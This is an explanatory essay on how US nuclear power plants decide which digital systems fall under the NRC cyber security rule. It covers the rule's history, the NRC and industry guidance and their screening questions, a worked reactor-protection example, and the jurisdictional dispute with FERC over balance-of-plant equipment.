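# Which digital systems a nuclear plant must protect: scoping under the NRC cyber security rule

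## The NRC cyber security rule and where it came from

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and regulates civilian nuclear facilities. Its commissioners, together "the Commission", vote on rules and policy. Its officials, "the staff", draft those rules, review applications and inspect plants. A company that runs a nuclear power plant holds an NRC licence and, as the licensee, must meet the regulations at its site. Since 2009 those regulations have included a cyber security rule, section 73.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.54), which requires licensees to protect the computers and networks that serve safety, security and emergency preparedness.

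Each licensee must analyse its own site to determine which of its digital assets (programmable devices, computers, network components and software) the rule covers, because the rule does not list specific devices. Every asset identified as covered requires security controls, paperwork and inspections. An asset wrongly left out may give an attacker a way in.

### From the reactor to the grid

In the reactor of a typical US plant, fission in uranium fuel heats water. The heat makes steam, which spins a turbine that drives a generator. A condenser turns the used steam back into water, and feedwater pumps send it back to be heated again. The generator's current goes through a transformer to a switchyard, where the plant connects to the grid. Engineers use the term "balance of plant" for the machinery outside the reactor's safety systems, including the turbine, the generator and the feedwater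 equipment.

The safety systems shut the reactor down, keep the fuel cool and contain radioactive material. Cooling has to continue after shutdown because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, and spent fuel needs years under water for the same reason. If an attacker disables the cooling equipment, the reactor core or the spent fuel can be damaged and radioactive material can escape. The NRC's *Alternative Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactors* (2024) gives this as the reason for protecting that equipment.

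Balance-of-plant equipment is hard to classify. Losing the feedwater pumps does not by itself melt fuel, but it removes the reactor's normal way of shedding heat, so the reactor shuts down automatically (a "scram" or "trip"). For the owner this mostly means lost revenue, and the grid suddenly loses a large power source. The plant also has to rely on its safety systems to remove heat, which operators would prefer to avoid.

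Digital devices are found throughout these systems, including controllers on pumps and turbines, reactor instruments, the security force's cameras and door locks, emergency telephones, and the tools technicians carry. In *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems* (2021), its denial of an industry petition to narrow the rule, the NRC accepted that the systems associated with the protected functions may contain "hundreds and possibly thousands" of digital assets, and that some of these may need no protection. The petition gave fax machines, pagers, hand-held calibration devices and certain calculators as examples.

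A controller that could disable emergency cooling matters more than a fax machine, but many devices are harder to rank. The NRC's *Cybersecurity* (2026), the inspection procedure in use since January 2026, directs inspectors to look first at devices that serve safety functions, then at firewalls and other equipment on the boundaries between networks, then at monitoring and detection tools. Balance-of-plant devices rank near the bottom, and inspectors may leave them out of their sample.

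### The attacker the plant must be ready for

The NRC limits the threats a licensee must defend against by setting a design basis threat (DBT), which describes the kind of adversary a licensee can reasonably be expected to face and that adversary's capabilities. The agency bases the DBT on assessments of how terrorist groups operate and concentrates on attackers other than states. For a power plant, the relevant threat is radiological sabotage, a deliberate act that could endanger the public through exposure to radiation. Cyber attack is one of the methods the DBT includes.

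When the Commission revised the DBT in 2003, the NRC (2003) described it as the "largest reasonable threat" that a regulated private guard force should have to meet under existing law. This standard depends on both a judgement about what a private company can be asked to do and a forecast of what attackers might try. The details are Safeguards Information, a legal category of sensitive but unclassified material that the NRC withholds from the public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the cyber security rule how capable an attacker plants must defend against, which makes it hard to judge from public documents whether a plant's list of protected systems is long enough.

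### From secret orders to a public rule

The NRC's first cyber requirements after the attacks of 11 September 2001 came as orders, which can change a licence at once, without the public comment that a new rule needs. On 25 February 2002 the agency issued order EA-02-026 to all 104 commercial nuclear power plants (NRC, 2002). *Order Modifying Licenses*, the public text of that order, gave licensees 20 days to submit a schedule and until 31 August 2002 to finish. It mentions no cyber measures because the requirements were in a secret attachment. The evidence that they included cyber security comes from later NRC accounts, including a 2021 statement that the order had required licensees to address certain cyber threats at their facilities.

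A second order, EA-03-086, followed on 29 April 2003. It imposed the revised DBT and added to what licensees had to do about cyber attack. Licensees rewrote their security plans in response to these two orders and two others, on site access and guard training, and the Commission finished approving the new plans in October 2004.

The Commission had told licensees from the start that the orders were interim and that a public rule would follow. It published the proposed rule, *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2006), on 26 October 2006, partly to make the orders' requirements generally applicable. The cyber provisions went further, and the agency counted them among the new measures it had identified while reviewing plans, inspecting sites and watching force-on-force exercises, in which a mock adversary attacks a plant.

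The proposal put cyber security in § 73.55(m), one paragraph of the section on physical protection, which otherwise covers measures such as barriers, alarms and armed guards. The NRC (2006) announced the whole proposal as a revision of physical security requirements. Under paragraph (m), licensees would have had to protect computer systems whose compromise would harm safety, security or emergency preparedness, and to assess and manage their cyber risks. The industry's petition later concerned how broadly the Commission meant this language to apply.

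The comment period closed on 26 March 2007 after two extensions, and the NRC received 48 letters. Writing for the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, Waiters (2007) acknowledged in *Nuclear Energy Institute Comments on Proposed Power Reactor Security Requirements* how difficult it was to turn orders containing secret material into a public rule. Another commenter thought a cyber programme was quite feasible because electric utilities, chemical plants and refineries already ran them for control systems much like those in a nuclear plant's balance of plant. Several commenters objected to placing the cyber requirements in a section about guards, who do not run cyber security.

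The final rule of 27 March 2009 moved the provisions to their own section, § 73.54. The NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) gave two reasons. The agency agreed with commenters that cyber security requires specific technical knowledge and that security personnel would not necessarily carry it out. A stand-alone section would also allow the NRC to extend the requirements to other types of facility later.

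The separation was only partial, and it determined who would do the work more than what the work was for. Some commenters had wanted cyber security removed from the physical protection programme altogether, but the NRC refused, calling the two "intrinsically linked". Under § 73.54 the cyber programme is still a component of the physical protection programme, and the NRC reviews and approves both in the same way.

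As a result, every licensee now needed a separate cyber security plan, and operating plants had to submit theirs for approval by 23 November 2009. The NRC dropped its proposal to require the same for the other revised security plans, reasoning that most of those requirements repeated the orders and that it had approved the plans as recently as 2004. It kept the requirement for cyber security plans, which is fairly good evidence that it saw § 73.54 as new, and it described the section as a substantial improvement on the 2002 order.

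Licensees took most of the next decade to put their plans into practice. In 2013 the NRC began inspecting them against a set of interim milestones, one of which was to have identified all their critical systems and assets. It had inspected every licensee by 2016, and in 2017 it began checking that the full programmes were in place.

### Rule, regulatory guide, industry document

The NRC cyber security rule is short and general, so a plant engineer deciding whether a particular pump controller must be protected will probably not start from it. The practical detail is in two further layers of documents, which have much less legal force.

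The rule is binding. It defines which functions and kinds of harm it covers, and the Commission can change it only through a public rulemaking. eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, the text in the government's online edition of the regulations as of July 2026, records only one amendment since 2009, in November 2015. Lists of protected assets have changed much more, through interpretation and guidance.

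The NRC published RG 5.71, its regulatory guide for this rule, in January 2010. The guide describes one way of complying that the NRC accepts, and a licensee may propose another. It introduced the term "critical digital asset" (CDA), which does not appear in the rule, for an asset that a licensee must protect because its compromise could adversely affect one of the protected functions. It also introduced a step-by-step process for finding such assets. A guide cannot waive a duty in the rule or create a new one, but it can make an existing duty much heavier or lighter. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a new version of RG 5.71 with about 19 percent fewer security controls, arguing that the guide should focus more on safety and security and less on general cyber hygiene. The cut would not require any change to § 73.54.

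The industry writes the third layer of guidance. NEI 08-09 is a template for the cyber security plan, and the NRC has found both it and RG 5.71 acceptable. NEI 10-04 helps a licensee identify the systems and assets subject to the rule. NEI 13-10 explains how to apply controls to the assets already identified and offers a shorter process for many of them. NEI is a trade association, so its documents have authority only to the extent that the NRC accepts them.

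They can still become binding on a plant. Once the NRC approves a plan that a licensee has written from the NEI 08-09 template, the plan becomes part of the plant's licensing basis, and NRC inspectors check the site against it as well as against the rule. The licensee must then apply to the NRC for a licence amendment to make any change that might make the plan less effective. According to the same inspection procedure, the industry was still working out which emergency planning and balance-of-plant devices counted as critical during the full-programme inspections, and NEI 10-04 and NEI 13-10 changed as it did so.

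### "High assurance"

Section 73.54 requires licensees to provide "high assurance" that their systems are adequately protected against cyber attack, up to and including the design basis threat. NRC safety regulation normally uses the phrase "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", which sounds less strict to an ordinary reader.

In an October 2016 decision about force-on-force inspections, the Commission stated that "high assurance" and "reasonable assurance" are equivalent "when it comes to determining what level of regulation is appropriate". It repeated the point in a 2018 decision on advanced reactors. Summarising the 2016 decision ten years later, the NRC said that nobody should apply the security regulations with a "zero risk" mentality. The current cyber inspection procedure expressly adopts this reading.

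The older documents give the Commission some support, since it seems to have used "reasonable assurance" and "high assurance" for much the same aim long before it declared them equal. In the 2002 order, it justified its requirements as providing "reasonable assurance" that the public would remain adequately protected. In the 2003 announcement of the revised DBT, it used "high assurance" to describe defending against the DBT, also for the sake of adequate protection.

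Even so, the wording has caused disputes. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, complained in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Bypasses its Own Regulations* that the staff had invoked "high assurance" to justify a new position on how licensees verify workers' identities. That dispute did not involve computers, but the staff could invoke the phrase in the same way over an asset list. Strictly, the phrase governs how confident a licensee must be in its protection, not which devices it must protect, but in borderline cases the first question can affect the second. A licensee that cannot rule out some remote path from a device to a safety function has more reason to list the device if the standard is close to certainty than if it is reasonable confidence.

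The June 2026 proposal would settle the matter by writing "reasonable assurance" into § 73.54(a) and five other security provisions. If the Commission's reading is right, the substitution would remove a source of argument without changing the substance of the rule. But it is part of a much larger package of security changes, which the NRC expects to save industry and the agency between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, attacked that package in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) as a way to save reactor owners money by weakening protection against terrorists.

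Comments on the proposal closed on 27 July 2026, and it was probably still pending three months later. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported on 28 October that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations the NRC had finalised under the executive order that prompted both rules.

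## How the 2009 rule defines what must be protected

Three short passages of § 73.54 set the scope of the rule. Paragraph (a)(1) identifies the plant functions it covers, and paragraph (a)(2) identifies the kinds of harm a licensee must guard against. Paragraph (b)(1) requires the licensee to analyse its own systems and determine which assets need protection. None of these passages names specific devices, so plants draw up their lists of protected assets by following a procedure in RG 5.71 and the industry documents.

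### Functions, harms and assets

Paragraph (a)(1), in the text that eCFR publishes, requires licensees to protect digital computer and communication systems and networks "associated with" any of the following:

- (i) safety-related and important-to-safety functions, such as shutting down the reactor or detecting a fire;
- (ii) security functions, such as detecting intruders and controlling doors;
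- (iii) emergency preparedness functions, including communications with people off site;
- (iv) support systems and equipment, such as a power supply or air conditioning, if their compromise would "adversely impact" safety, security or emergency preparedness.

Guidance documents shorten safety, security and emergency preparedness functions to "SSEP functions". "Safety-related" has a settled meaning in NRC regulation. It covers equipment that must work during and after the accidents in the plant's design basis to keep the coolant in, shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, and limit any release of radiation. "Important to safety" is wider and much less settled. It usually includes fire protection and earthquake monitoring, and the NRC later used it to bring some turbine and feedwater systems under the rule.

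"Associated with" is a loose phrase, because equipment can be related to a safety function without being able to harm it. If an attacker wiped a server that stores old calibration records for safety instruments, the instruments would keep working, but it would be hard to argue that the server is not associated with safety. In 2006 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had proposed a tighter test, which covered a system only if its compromise would harm an SSEP function. The final rule keeps this condition only for support systems, and any other system falls within (a)(1) if it is associated with an SSEP function.

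Paragraph (a)(2) limits the duty to attacks that would "adversely impact" the integrity or confidentiality of data or software, block access to data, services or systems, or "adversely impact" the operation of systems and equipment. An attacker who alters a shutdown setting harms integrity, and one who copies the layout of the alarm system harms confidentiality. Locking operators out of a display denies access, and stopping a pump from responding to commands harms operation. A licensee has no duty to guard against an attack that would do none of these things, even if the target is close to a safety function.

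How much this phrase excludes is debatable. Read literally, it excludes little, because the harm in (a)(2) is to data, software or equipment, not to the safety function itself. Wiping the calibration server would count. The item on denial of access does not contain the words "adversely impact" at all. The phrase excludes far more if the relevant harm is to an SSEP function, which is the reading behind the definition of a critical digital asset (CDA) in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (RG 5.71, 2010).

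The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual for inspectors, *Cybersecurity Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026), currently defines "adverse impact" as a "direct deleterious effect" on a critical digital asset (CDA), such as a lost function, lower reliability or a weaker ability to detect intruders. The one exception is when the compromise of a support system only makes equipment actuate as designed or "fail safe", without radiological sabotage. The definition applies to assets already identified as CDAs, so it is of limited help in deciding which assets to identify.

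Paragraph (b)(1) lets a licensee narrow the scope somewhat further. While (a)(1) concerns systems and networks, (b)(1) concerns the assets that need protection, so a licensee may conclude that the rule covers a system but that some devices inside it do not need protection. The industry's template for security plans, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2010), made this distinction unclear. Its scope section labels all the digital systems and networks associated with the listed functions "Critical Digital Assets", although a later section has a narrower test. A plant that applied the scope section literally would have had trouble excluding anything.

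### From the plant's systems to a list of devices

The procedure in RG 5.71 begins with a senior manager sponsoring the programme and the licensee forming a cyber security team. The team needs knowledge of digital technology, plant operations and engineering, physical security, and emergency planning. Its engineers must be able to trace a weakness in one device through the plant to its effect on an SSEP function. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also wants the team to have the authority to reach conclusions without regard to operational goals such as cost. This is difficult because the members usually work for the company that will pay to protect every asset they list.

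The team then goes through the plant's systems, which number in the hundreds at a typical plant. It can draw on the safety analysis report, the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, its technical specifications (the operating limits and tests in its licence) and its maintenance records. At this stage it does not matter whether a system is digital. For each system, the team works out the worst consequence of a compromise, ignoring existing protections such as firewalls, which it considers later when choosing security controls. If equipment has no direct SSEP function, the team checks whether a compromise could spread to something that has one.

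RG 5.71 treats a system as a "critical system" if it meets any of five conditions:

- it performs an SSEP function, or the plant relies on it for one;
- it could affect an SSEP function or the critical equipment that performs it;
- it provides a pathway by which an attacker could reach critical equipment;
- it supports critical equipment;
- it protects any of this equipment from cyber attack.

The team applies almost the same conditions to individual digital devices, and any device that meets one of them is a CDA. Under the conditions on pathways, support and protection, adding one device to the list can require adding others. A device that supports a CDA becomes a CDA, and so does a device that provides a pathway to the supporting device. If every computer in a plant shared one network, a team that applied the procedure mechanically would list them all.

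NEI 08-09 uses a simpler test, under which the team looks for devices with a "direct or supporting role" in the proper functioning of a critical system. The team considers pathways later, when it reviews the connections of the CDAs it has already found. The two documents should lead to similar lists if the team does this review carefully, but a device that provides a path to a critical system without helping it function is easier to miss under NEI 08-09.

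RG 5.71 defines connections broadly, including chains of wired or wireless links and indirect connections such as a "sneaker net", in which somebody carries data from one machine to another on a thumb drive. The rule treats standalone systems the same as connected ones. Standalone systems are harder to attack from outside, but a technician can still insert an infected disk.

Next the team checks its paperwork against the plant. Team members start at each CDA and follow every communication cable to its end, noting firewalls and other barriers. They also check the power, ventilation and fire suppression each device depends on. If they cannot physically follow a cable, they may test the connection electronically. Under NEI 08-09, they wait for a scheduled outage if the test might disturb operations. Any connection missing from the drawings goes into the plant's corrective action programme, its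 system for recording and fixing problems.

For each critical system and CDA, the team records what it is, what it does and what would happen if it were compromised. RG 5.71 has no similar list of what to record for the devices a team rejects, although an inspector has as much reason to look at those. In practice, the reasons for excluding a device are mostly in the completed screening forms. The licensee does not have to send its analysis to the NRC for approval, but it must let inspectors see it, and under § 73.54(h) it must keep the supporting records until its licence ends.

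### The screening questions

NEI 10-04 turns the procedure into questions. It starts with three about safety systems, followed by six that pick out other systems important to safety. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Cyber Security Control Assessments* (2017), a revision of NEI 13-10, reproduces those six from the 2012 edition. In plainer words they are:

1. Could the failure of this system harm any of the functions in the safety-system questions?
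2. Is it part of the main means of dealing with a disturbance that threatens a barrier around the radioactive fuel?
3. Does operating experience or a probabilistic risk assessment show that its function matters to public health and safety?
4. Does it give operators live information on the plant's condition that they need during disturbances and accidents?
5. Is it balance-of-plant equipment that could affect reactivity (the rate of the chain reaction) and cause an unplanned shutdown or disturbance?
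6. Does the plant need it to maintain defence in depth and diversity, meaning several different layers of protection?

A separate test determines whether an individual device is a CDA. *Endorsement of NEI White Paper, "Changes to NEI 10-04 and NEI 13-10"* (Gross, 2020) sets out this test and proposes new wording for its balance-of-plant part. A device is a CDA if it performs an SSEP function or could harm one, or if its compromise would cause a shutdown or disturbance through the balance of plant. It is also a CDA if it provides support, such as power or ventilation, whose compromise would harm an SSEP function, or if it isolates, protects or monitors the network boundary around other CDAs.

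Plants have turned this guidance into forms. Thomas, Thow and colleagues (2014) assessed new control-room and maintenance technology for Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Their report, *Cyber Security Evaluation of II&C Technologies*, includes a shortened form based on those then in use. The table condenses the shortened form's questions.

| Part of the form | What the preparer has to answer |
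|---|---|
| Safety-related | Does the plant already classify this equipment as safety-related, in its qualification, its maintenance documents or the papers for a new modification? |
| Important to safety | Does the plant use it for fire protection, earthquake monitoring, post-accident monitoring or safe shutdown? Could it trip the reactor? Is it the main way of passing a test in the technical specifications? Do emergency operating procedures call for it? Does it show operators the state of an SSEP function during an accident? |
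| Security | Does it help to control access, issue badges, search people, detect intruders, assess alarms, light the site or keep guards in contact? Does it supply back-up power for alarms, communications or vehicle barriers? |
| Emergency preparedness | Does the emergency plan require it? Do staff use it to communicate in a radiological emergency? Does it affect the plant's ability to declare an emergency and notify others? |
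| Support | Could its compromise harm a safety, security or emergency preparedness function? |

One "yes" makes the device a CDA. If every answer is "no", the preparer records that § 73.54 does not apply, and an independent reviewer, the assessment team and a site manager sign the form. The answers are not scored or weighed against one another, and the likelihood of an attack is not considered. Thomas and colleagues observed that the NRC did not recognise risk-based assessments of digital assets.

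The safety-related questions are easy to answer because the plant's engineers have already labeled the equipment. The support questions are much harder, since "could its compromise harm a safety function" more or less restates the whole scoping problem. The form also has questions about attack routes, such as wireless links and portable media, but these come after the decision on whether the device is a CDA and do not affect it.

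### A reactor protection channel and four devices around it

In an invented but fairly ordinary arrangement, a digital processor reads the reactor coolant pressure and votes to shut the reactor down if the pressure passes a limit. Three more channels do the same with their own sensors, and two votes out of four cause a shutdown. Every few months a technician plugs a laptop into the processor to test it and adjust its settings. A network switch carries the channel's readings to a control room display and to a historian, a server that stores plant data for engineers and has read-only access. A small digital controller regulates the channel's power supply.

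The processor is easy to classify because the plant already lists it as safety-related, so the first answer on the form is "yes" and the processor is a CDA. The three other channels do not change this, because the team has to assume the worst case without credit for existing safeguards, and an attack that works on one channel may well work on four that run the same software.

The laptop spends most of the year in a locker, has no permanent connection to anything and has no safety classification. But if an attacker had infected it, it could load a false pressure limit into the processor. Under RG 5.71, the laptop is a CDA because it provides a pathway to another CDA. The result from the form is less certain, because only its question on support systems clearly applies, and a preparer might not think of a laptop as a support system. In 2014, Thomas and colleagues judged that field workers'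 tablets were not CDAs and would probably count as measuring and test equipment. However, they assumed that the basic tablets could not connect to the control networks, whereas this laptop can.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Review of NEI 10-04*, a letter of 20 May 2022, treats digital test and maintenance equipment for safety systems as within the rule even if it has no permanent connection. The plant must therefore protect a laptop used to test or maintain those systems. The remaining questions are mostly administrative, such as whether to list each laptop separately or manage them all through the plant's programme for portable devices. The NRC addressed the treatment of this equipment in a 2017 answer that is not public.

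The switch is a CDA because operators depend on it for live readings during an accident. This holds whether the switch is treated as providing the information or only as supporting the display that provides it. If the switch also keeps the channel's traffic apart from other traffic, it qualifies as a boundary device too. Deciding how far to follow the cables is harder. Thomas and colleagues drew a line at the display, which comes next. They would generally leave out a "dumb" screen that receives only a video signal, but a screen with any other digital communication could be a CDA, and an interactive one probably would be.

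Two competent teams could easily disagree about whether the power supply controller must be protected. Engineers normally design a protection channel so that losing power counts as a vote to shut down. If an attacker can only cut the power, the channel fails safe, and there is no adverse impact under the inspection manual's definition. But an attacker might instead hold the voltage slightly too low, so that the processor keeps running and gives wrong readings. The team has to determine whether the hardware prevents this.

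The form also has a separate question on whether the equipment could trip the reactor. A controller that feeds one channel can produce only one vote to trip, but one that feeds two can cause a shutdown, so the answer becomes "yes" even though the shutdown is safe. It is sensible to list the controller unless the engineers can show both that loss of power is the only possible result and that this loss cannot shut down the reactor.

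The phrase "read-only" is misleading for the historian because it describes only the account's permissions. An ordinary network cable carries traffic in both directions, so an attacker who had taken over the historian could use the cable to attack the switch. That makes the historian a pathway, and therefore a CDA. In their general findings, Thomas and colleagues similarly concluded that a monitoring system is a CDA if it takes data directly from the plant's process computer or control system, but not if it takes the same data from a business server and staff use it for planning and maintenance rather than for running the plant.

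The plant could move the historian to the business network and put a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data out but not in, between that network and the plant systems. The diode would then be a CDA because it protects the channel. The historian could probably come off the list, although RG 5.71 includes one-way devices in its examples of indirect connections. If an emergency procedure requires operators to consult the historian, or the plant relies on it as the main evidence for a required test, the historian is a CDA regardless of which network it is on.

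In the arrangement as first described, the plant would probably protect all five devices, but only the processor gets there without an argument.

### Missing a pathway and listing everything

A team can leave out a device because its function looks harmless, without noticing which systems it can reach. The industry guidance had this problem too. In July 2012, the NRC accepted the second revision of NEI 10-04 except for two sections. One would have excluded certain security systems as a category. The other did not specify that test and maintenance equipment for safety systems was in scope, and the NRC did not resolve that point until March 2017. Plants were identifying their CDAs throughout those years, and a team that followed the document without reading the NRC's exceptions could have left out its maintenance laptops.

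A correct list can also become incomplete after the team finishes it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned in 2010 that off-the-shelf devices often have communication features, so adding one can unintentionally connect a standalone system to the outside. Section 73.54(d)(3) requires licensees to evaluate changes to protected assets before making them. Equipment can also arrive infected. Thow, who led the mock assessment team at Idaho, had earlier found malware on a vendor's system that a utility had not yet installed, so a list of installed assets would not have included the system. The investigation judged the incident non-malicious.

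A device left off the list of critical assets gets none of the controls that § 73.54 requires, and the omission may go unnoticed until somebody traces a cable, an inspector asks about the device or an attacker uses it. Under the current manual, inspectors check whether a critical asset accepts portable media, communicates with portable computers, or has an active network, serial or wireless link. These checks can reveal an unlisted device, but only if it connects to a listed asset that the inspector examines.

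The opposite error, listing everything, is obvious immediately because it creates so much work. Thomas and colleagues counted more than 138 security controls in the approved plans, with over 500 sub-controls. For each CDA, the licensee must apply each control, show that it does not apply, or justify an alternative. A plant with 1,000 CDAs would have at least 138,000 of these decisions to record. Grouping similar devices saves some of the writing, but the 2010 template still calls for analysing and protecting each one individually. Listing a device needlessly can also create an engineering problem, because some controls can interfere with the equipment and the template forbids any that would harm an SSEP function.

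The procedure encourages teams to list too many critical digital assets (CDAs). A single "yes" puts a device on the list, regardless of existing safeguards. An inspector can write up a licensee for omitting a device, but nothing in § 73.54 penalises listing too many. The wording is also vague. Gross reported that, on the balance-of-plant question, some licensees counted only changes of more than 20 percent in reactor power, while others counted any uncontrolled change. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry had expected "small handfuls" of CDAs, but plants found hundreds or thousands.

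The third revision of NEI 10-04, which the NRC accepted in full in 2022, gave licensees a few more grounds for deciding that a device is not a CDA. They may take account of alternative ways of performing an emergency preparedness function or a security support function. The NRC added that licensees may not extend guidance for one type of asset to another. For example, a plant may be able to leave an emergency telephone system off the list because it has a second one, but it cannot leave out a protection channel on the grounds that it has three others.

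## The question with FERC over balance-of-plant systems

Plants now check whether each balance-of-plant device could affect reactivity and cause an unplanned shutdown or disturbance. This test dates from an October 2010 policy decision, about nineteen months after the NRC published § 73.54. NRC staff had previously said in public that they did not think the rule covered most of this equipment. The agency changed its position after FERC took an interest in the same equipment.

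That regulator was the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which is responsible for the reliability of the US bulk power system, the large power stations and high-voltage lines behind local electricity networks. Under a 2005 law, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops and enforces mandatory standards for that system, with FERC overseeing its work. In January 2008, FERC issued Order 706, which approved eight of NERC's standards on cyber security, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. They require power companies to identify and protect the computers that matter most to the grid.

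Each of the eight standards exempted "facilities regulated by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission". The exemption spared nuclear plants from answering to two regulators, but it was safe for the grid only if the NRC's cyber requirements covered all the plant equipment the grid depends on.

### Where the NRC's requirements stopped

At a public meeting of the two commissions on 8 April 2008, NRC staff told FERC that their proposed rule would not cover "power continuity systems", the equipment that keeps a plant generating, or anything else without a direct link to reactor safety, security or emergency response. An NRC official said, "our regulations for cyber security go up to a certain point, and end". If the exemption applied to the whole plant, no mandatory cyber security rule would cover those systems.

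FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), issued on 18 September, proposed to close the gap by interpreting the exemption. Under this interpretation, the exemption had only ever covered the parts of a nuclear plant that the NRC regulates, so the CIP standards already applied to the rest. FERC also asked whether there was a clear line between the two groups. It suggested that the generator would seem to fall under the CIP standards and the motors that move the reactor's control rods under the NRC, though these are about the two easiest parts of the plant to classify.

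Of the 23 parties that commented, 17 owned or operated nuclear plants. The NRC staff supported the proposal but warned that its wording could defeat its purpose. The NRC's *Comments on the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Proposed Order on Mandatory Reliability Standards*, filed in November 2008, explained that "facility" in nuclear law usually means the entire power plant, including its cooling towers and switchyards. A licensee could therefore read an exemption for "facilities" regulated by the NRC as covering everything on the site. The staff suggested exempting only the portions of a plant within the NRC's authority "pertaining to cyber security". They also proposed a memorandum between the agencies, modelled on one the NRC had had with the workplace safety regulator since 1988.

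NEI opposed the clarification, arguing that no gap existed because the NRC already regulated the whole plant. The industry was, unusually, claiming that its regulator had more power than the regulator's own staff thought it had. This position made commercial sense because licensees would have to satisfy the NRC in any case, and if FERC went ahead they would also face NERC's audits and possible civil penalties.

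### Order 706-B

FERC rejected NEI's argument in Order 706-B, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, dated 19 March 2009. The NRC commissioners had approved § 73.54 in December 2008 but did not publish it until eight days after FERC's order, so FERC was judging the reach of a rule not yet in force.

NEI had relied partly on NEI 04-04, the industry's own cyber security programme, which every plant had put in place by May 2008. It covered generating equipment out to the first circuit breaker beyond the main transformer. NRC staff had endorsed it in 2005, and NEI argued that inspectors could cite a plant for breaking a standard it had imposed on itself. FERC praised the programme but pointed out that it was voluntary and that the NRC staff had disavowed NEI's claim that they could enforce it for non-safety equipment. Some companies added that their NEI membership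 bound them by contract to follow it, but FERC did not accept a contract with a trade association as a substitute for regulation.

NEI's next argument, which was better, relied on the NRC's "Maintenance Rule". Published in 1991, the rule requires plants to monitor how well their maintenance works, including on some equipment with no safety classification. It covers anything whose failure could shut the reactor down suddenly or set off a safety system, and NEI claimed that these were the same systems that keep the plant generating. FERC replied that the NRC had considered applying the rule to the entire balance of plant but had decided to include only the equipment that could "most directly threaten public health and safety". The NRC must therefore have thought that some balance-of-plant equipment fell outside the rule.

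The argument that came closest to the 2010 outcome concerned the clause on support systems in § 73.54. NEI said that a typical plant had "few, if any" systems that supported only continuity of operations, since the failure of almost any of them could cause a shutdown. Ameren, the owner of one plant, could not identify any equipment that mattered to the grid but fell outside the NRC's cyber requirements. FERC answered that the support clause covered only part of the balance of plant, and cited the NRC staff's statements as evidence.

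FERC reasonably relied on the NRC staff's account of the NRC's rule. That account showed that the NRC did not mean to cover the whole balance of plant, but not that the rule's wording would exclude much of it. NEI's engineering point remained unanswered. If nearly every important machine in the turbine hall can trip the reactor, a rule that counts a trip as harm to safety covers nearly all of them, whatever its drafters intended.

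Companies also complained about dual regulation, which they expected to duplicate inspections, training and record-keeping, and possibly impose contradictory requirements. FERC considered this speculative, noting that no commenter had identified a conflict between a CIP standard and the NRC's rule. A plant could write one operating manual to satisfy both.

The order's opening summary describes the CIP standards as applying to balance-of-plant equipment that the NRC does not regulate, but the remedy went somewhat further. In the operative paragraphs, FERC placed all balance-of-plant equipment under the CIP standards and let a licensee apply to NERC for an exception if it believed that § 73.54 covered a particular item. NERC would decide in consultation with the NRC. This closed the gap because equipment stayed under the CIP standards if nobody sought an exception for it. Not every device would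 need the full set of controls, since plants would first identify which of their assets were critical to the grid.

### A controller on both sides of the line

FERC believed that this gave licensees certainty because it understood from their comments that they already kept a clear division between safety equipment and balance of plant. In the same paragraph, it acknowledged that nobody had finished working out which balance-of-plant equipment the NRC's rule covered, and that coverage would probably vary by plant. NRC staff thought that "many" components fell outside the rule, while NEI thought that hardly any did.

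The definition FERC borrowed from the NRC's regulations on licensing fees did not help much. It defines the balance of plant as everything except the nuclear steam supply system, which includes the reactor core, the coolant system, and related auxiliary systems such as emergency core cooling. This division works for a construction project, but one for cyber security has to depend on what an attacker could do with a machine, which the definition leaves out.

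In a pressurised water reactor, the more common US type, hot water from the reactor passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbine. A digital feedwater controller, for example, measures the water level in the steam generators and the flows of steam and feedwater, then adjusts valves or pump speeds to keep the level steady. Its purpose is to keep the turbine supplied with steam.

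An attacker can disturb the reactor through a device that has no safety function, such as the one that controls the feedwater valves. If the attacker orders the valves to close, the water level in the steam generators falls, the protection system shuts down the reactor, and a separate set of safety pumps starts up to remove the remaining heat. If the attacker instead sends too much water, the extra flow cools the water returning to the reactor. Colder water is denser and slows neutrons more effectively, which normally speeds up the chain reaction, so the reactor's power rises until the controls or the protection system respond.

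A turbine controller can do much the same. If it suddenly shuts the steam valves, the reactor keeps producing heat that the turbine no longer takes. In a boiling water reactor, where the steam comes straight from the reactor vessel, the pressure rises and collapses some of the steam bubbles around the fuel. That increases reactivity, and the protection system has to shut the reactor down quickly.

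A team sorting equipment by purpose would leave both controllers to FERC and NERC, while one sorting by possible consequences might assign them to the NRC, but only if it counts a successful emergency shutdown as harm to safety. Such a shutdown is arguably harmless because every safety system has worked, but each shutdown relies on safety equipment that has some chance of failing, and an attacker who can choose when to trigger it might interfere with that equipment at the same time. Either way, the grid loses perhaps 1,000 megawatts, so on consequences alone the controllers belong under both regimes.

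FirstEnergy, a plant owner, told FERC that its question rested on a false premise, since much balance-of-plant equipment could indirectly affect safety. It thought splitting the equipment between two cyber regimes would be technically difficult and possibly unsafe. Two Canadian electricity organisations said in a joint comment that such an interconnected plant could not be cleanly divided. Ontario Power Generation noted that Canada did not have this problem because one nuclear regulator had jurisdiction over the entire plant.

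### The bright-line survey

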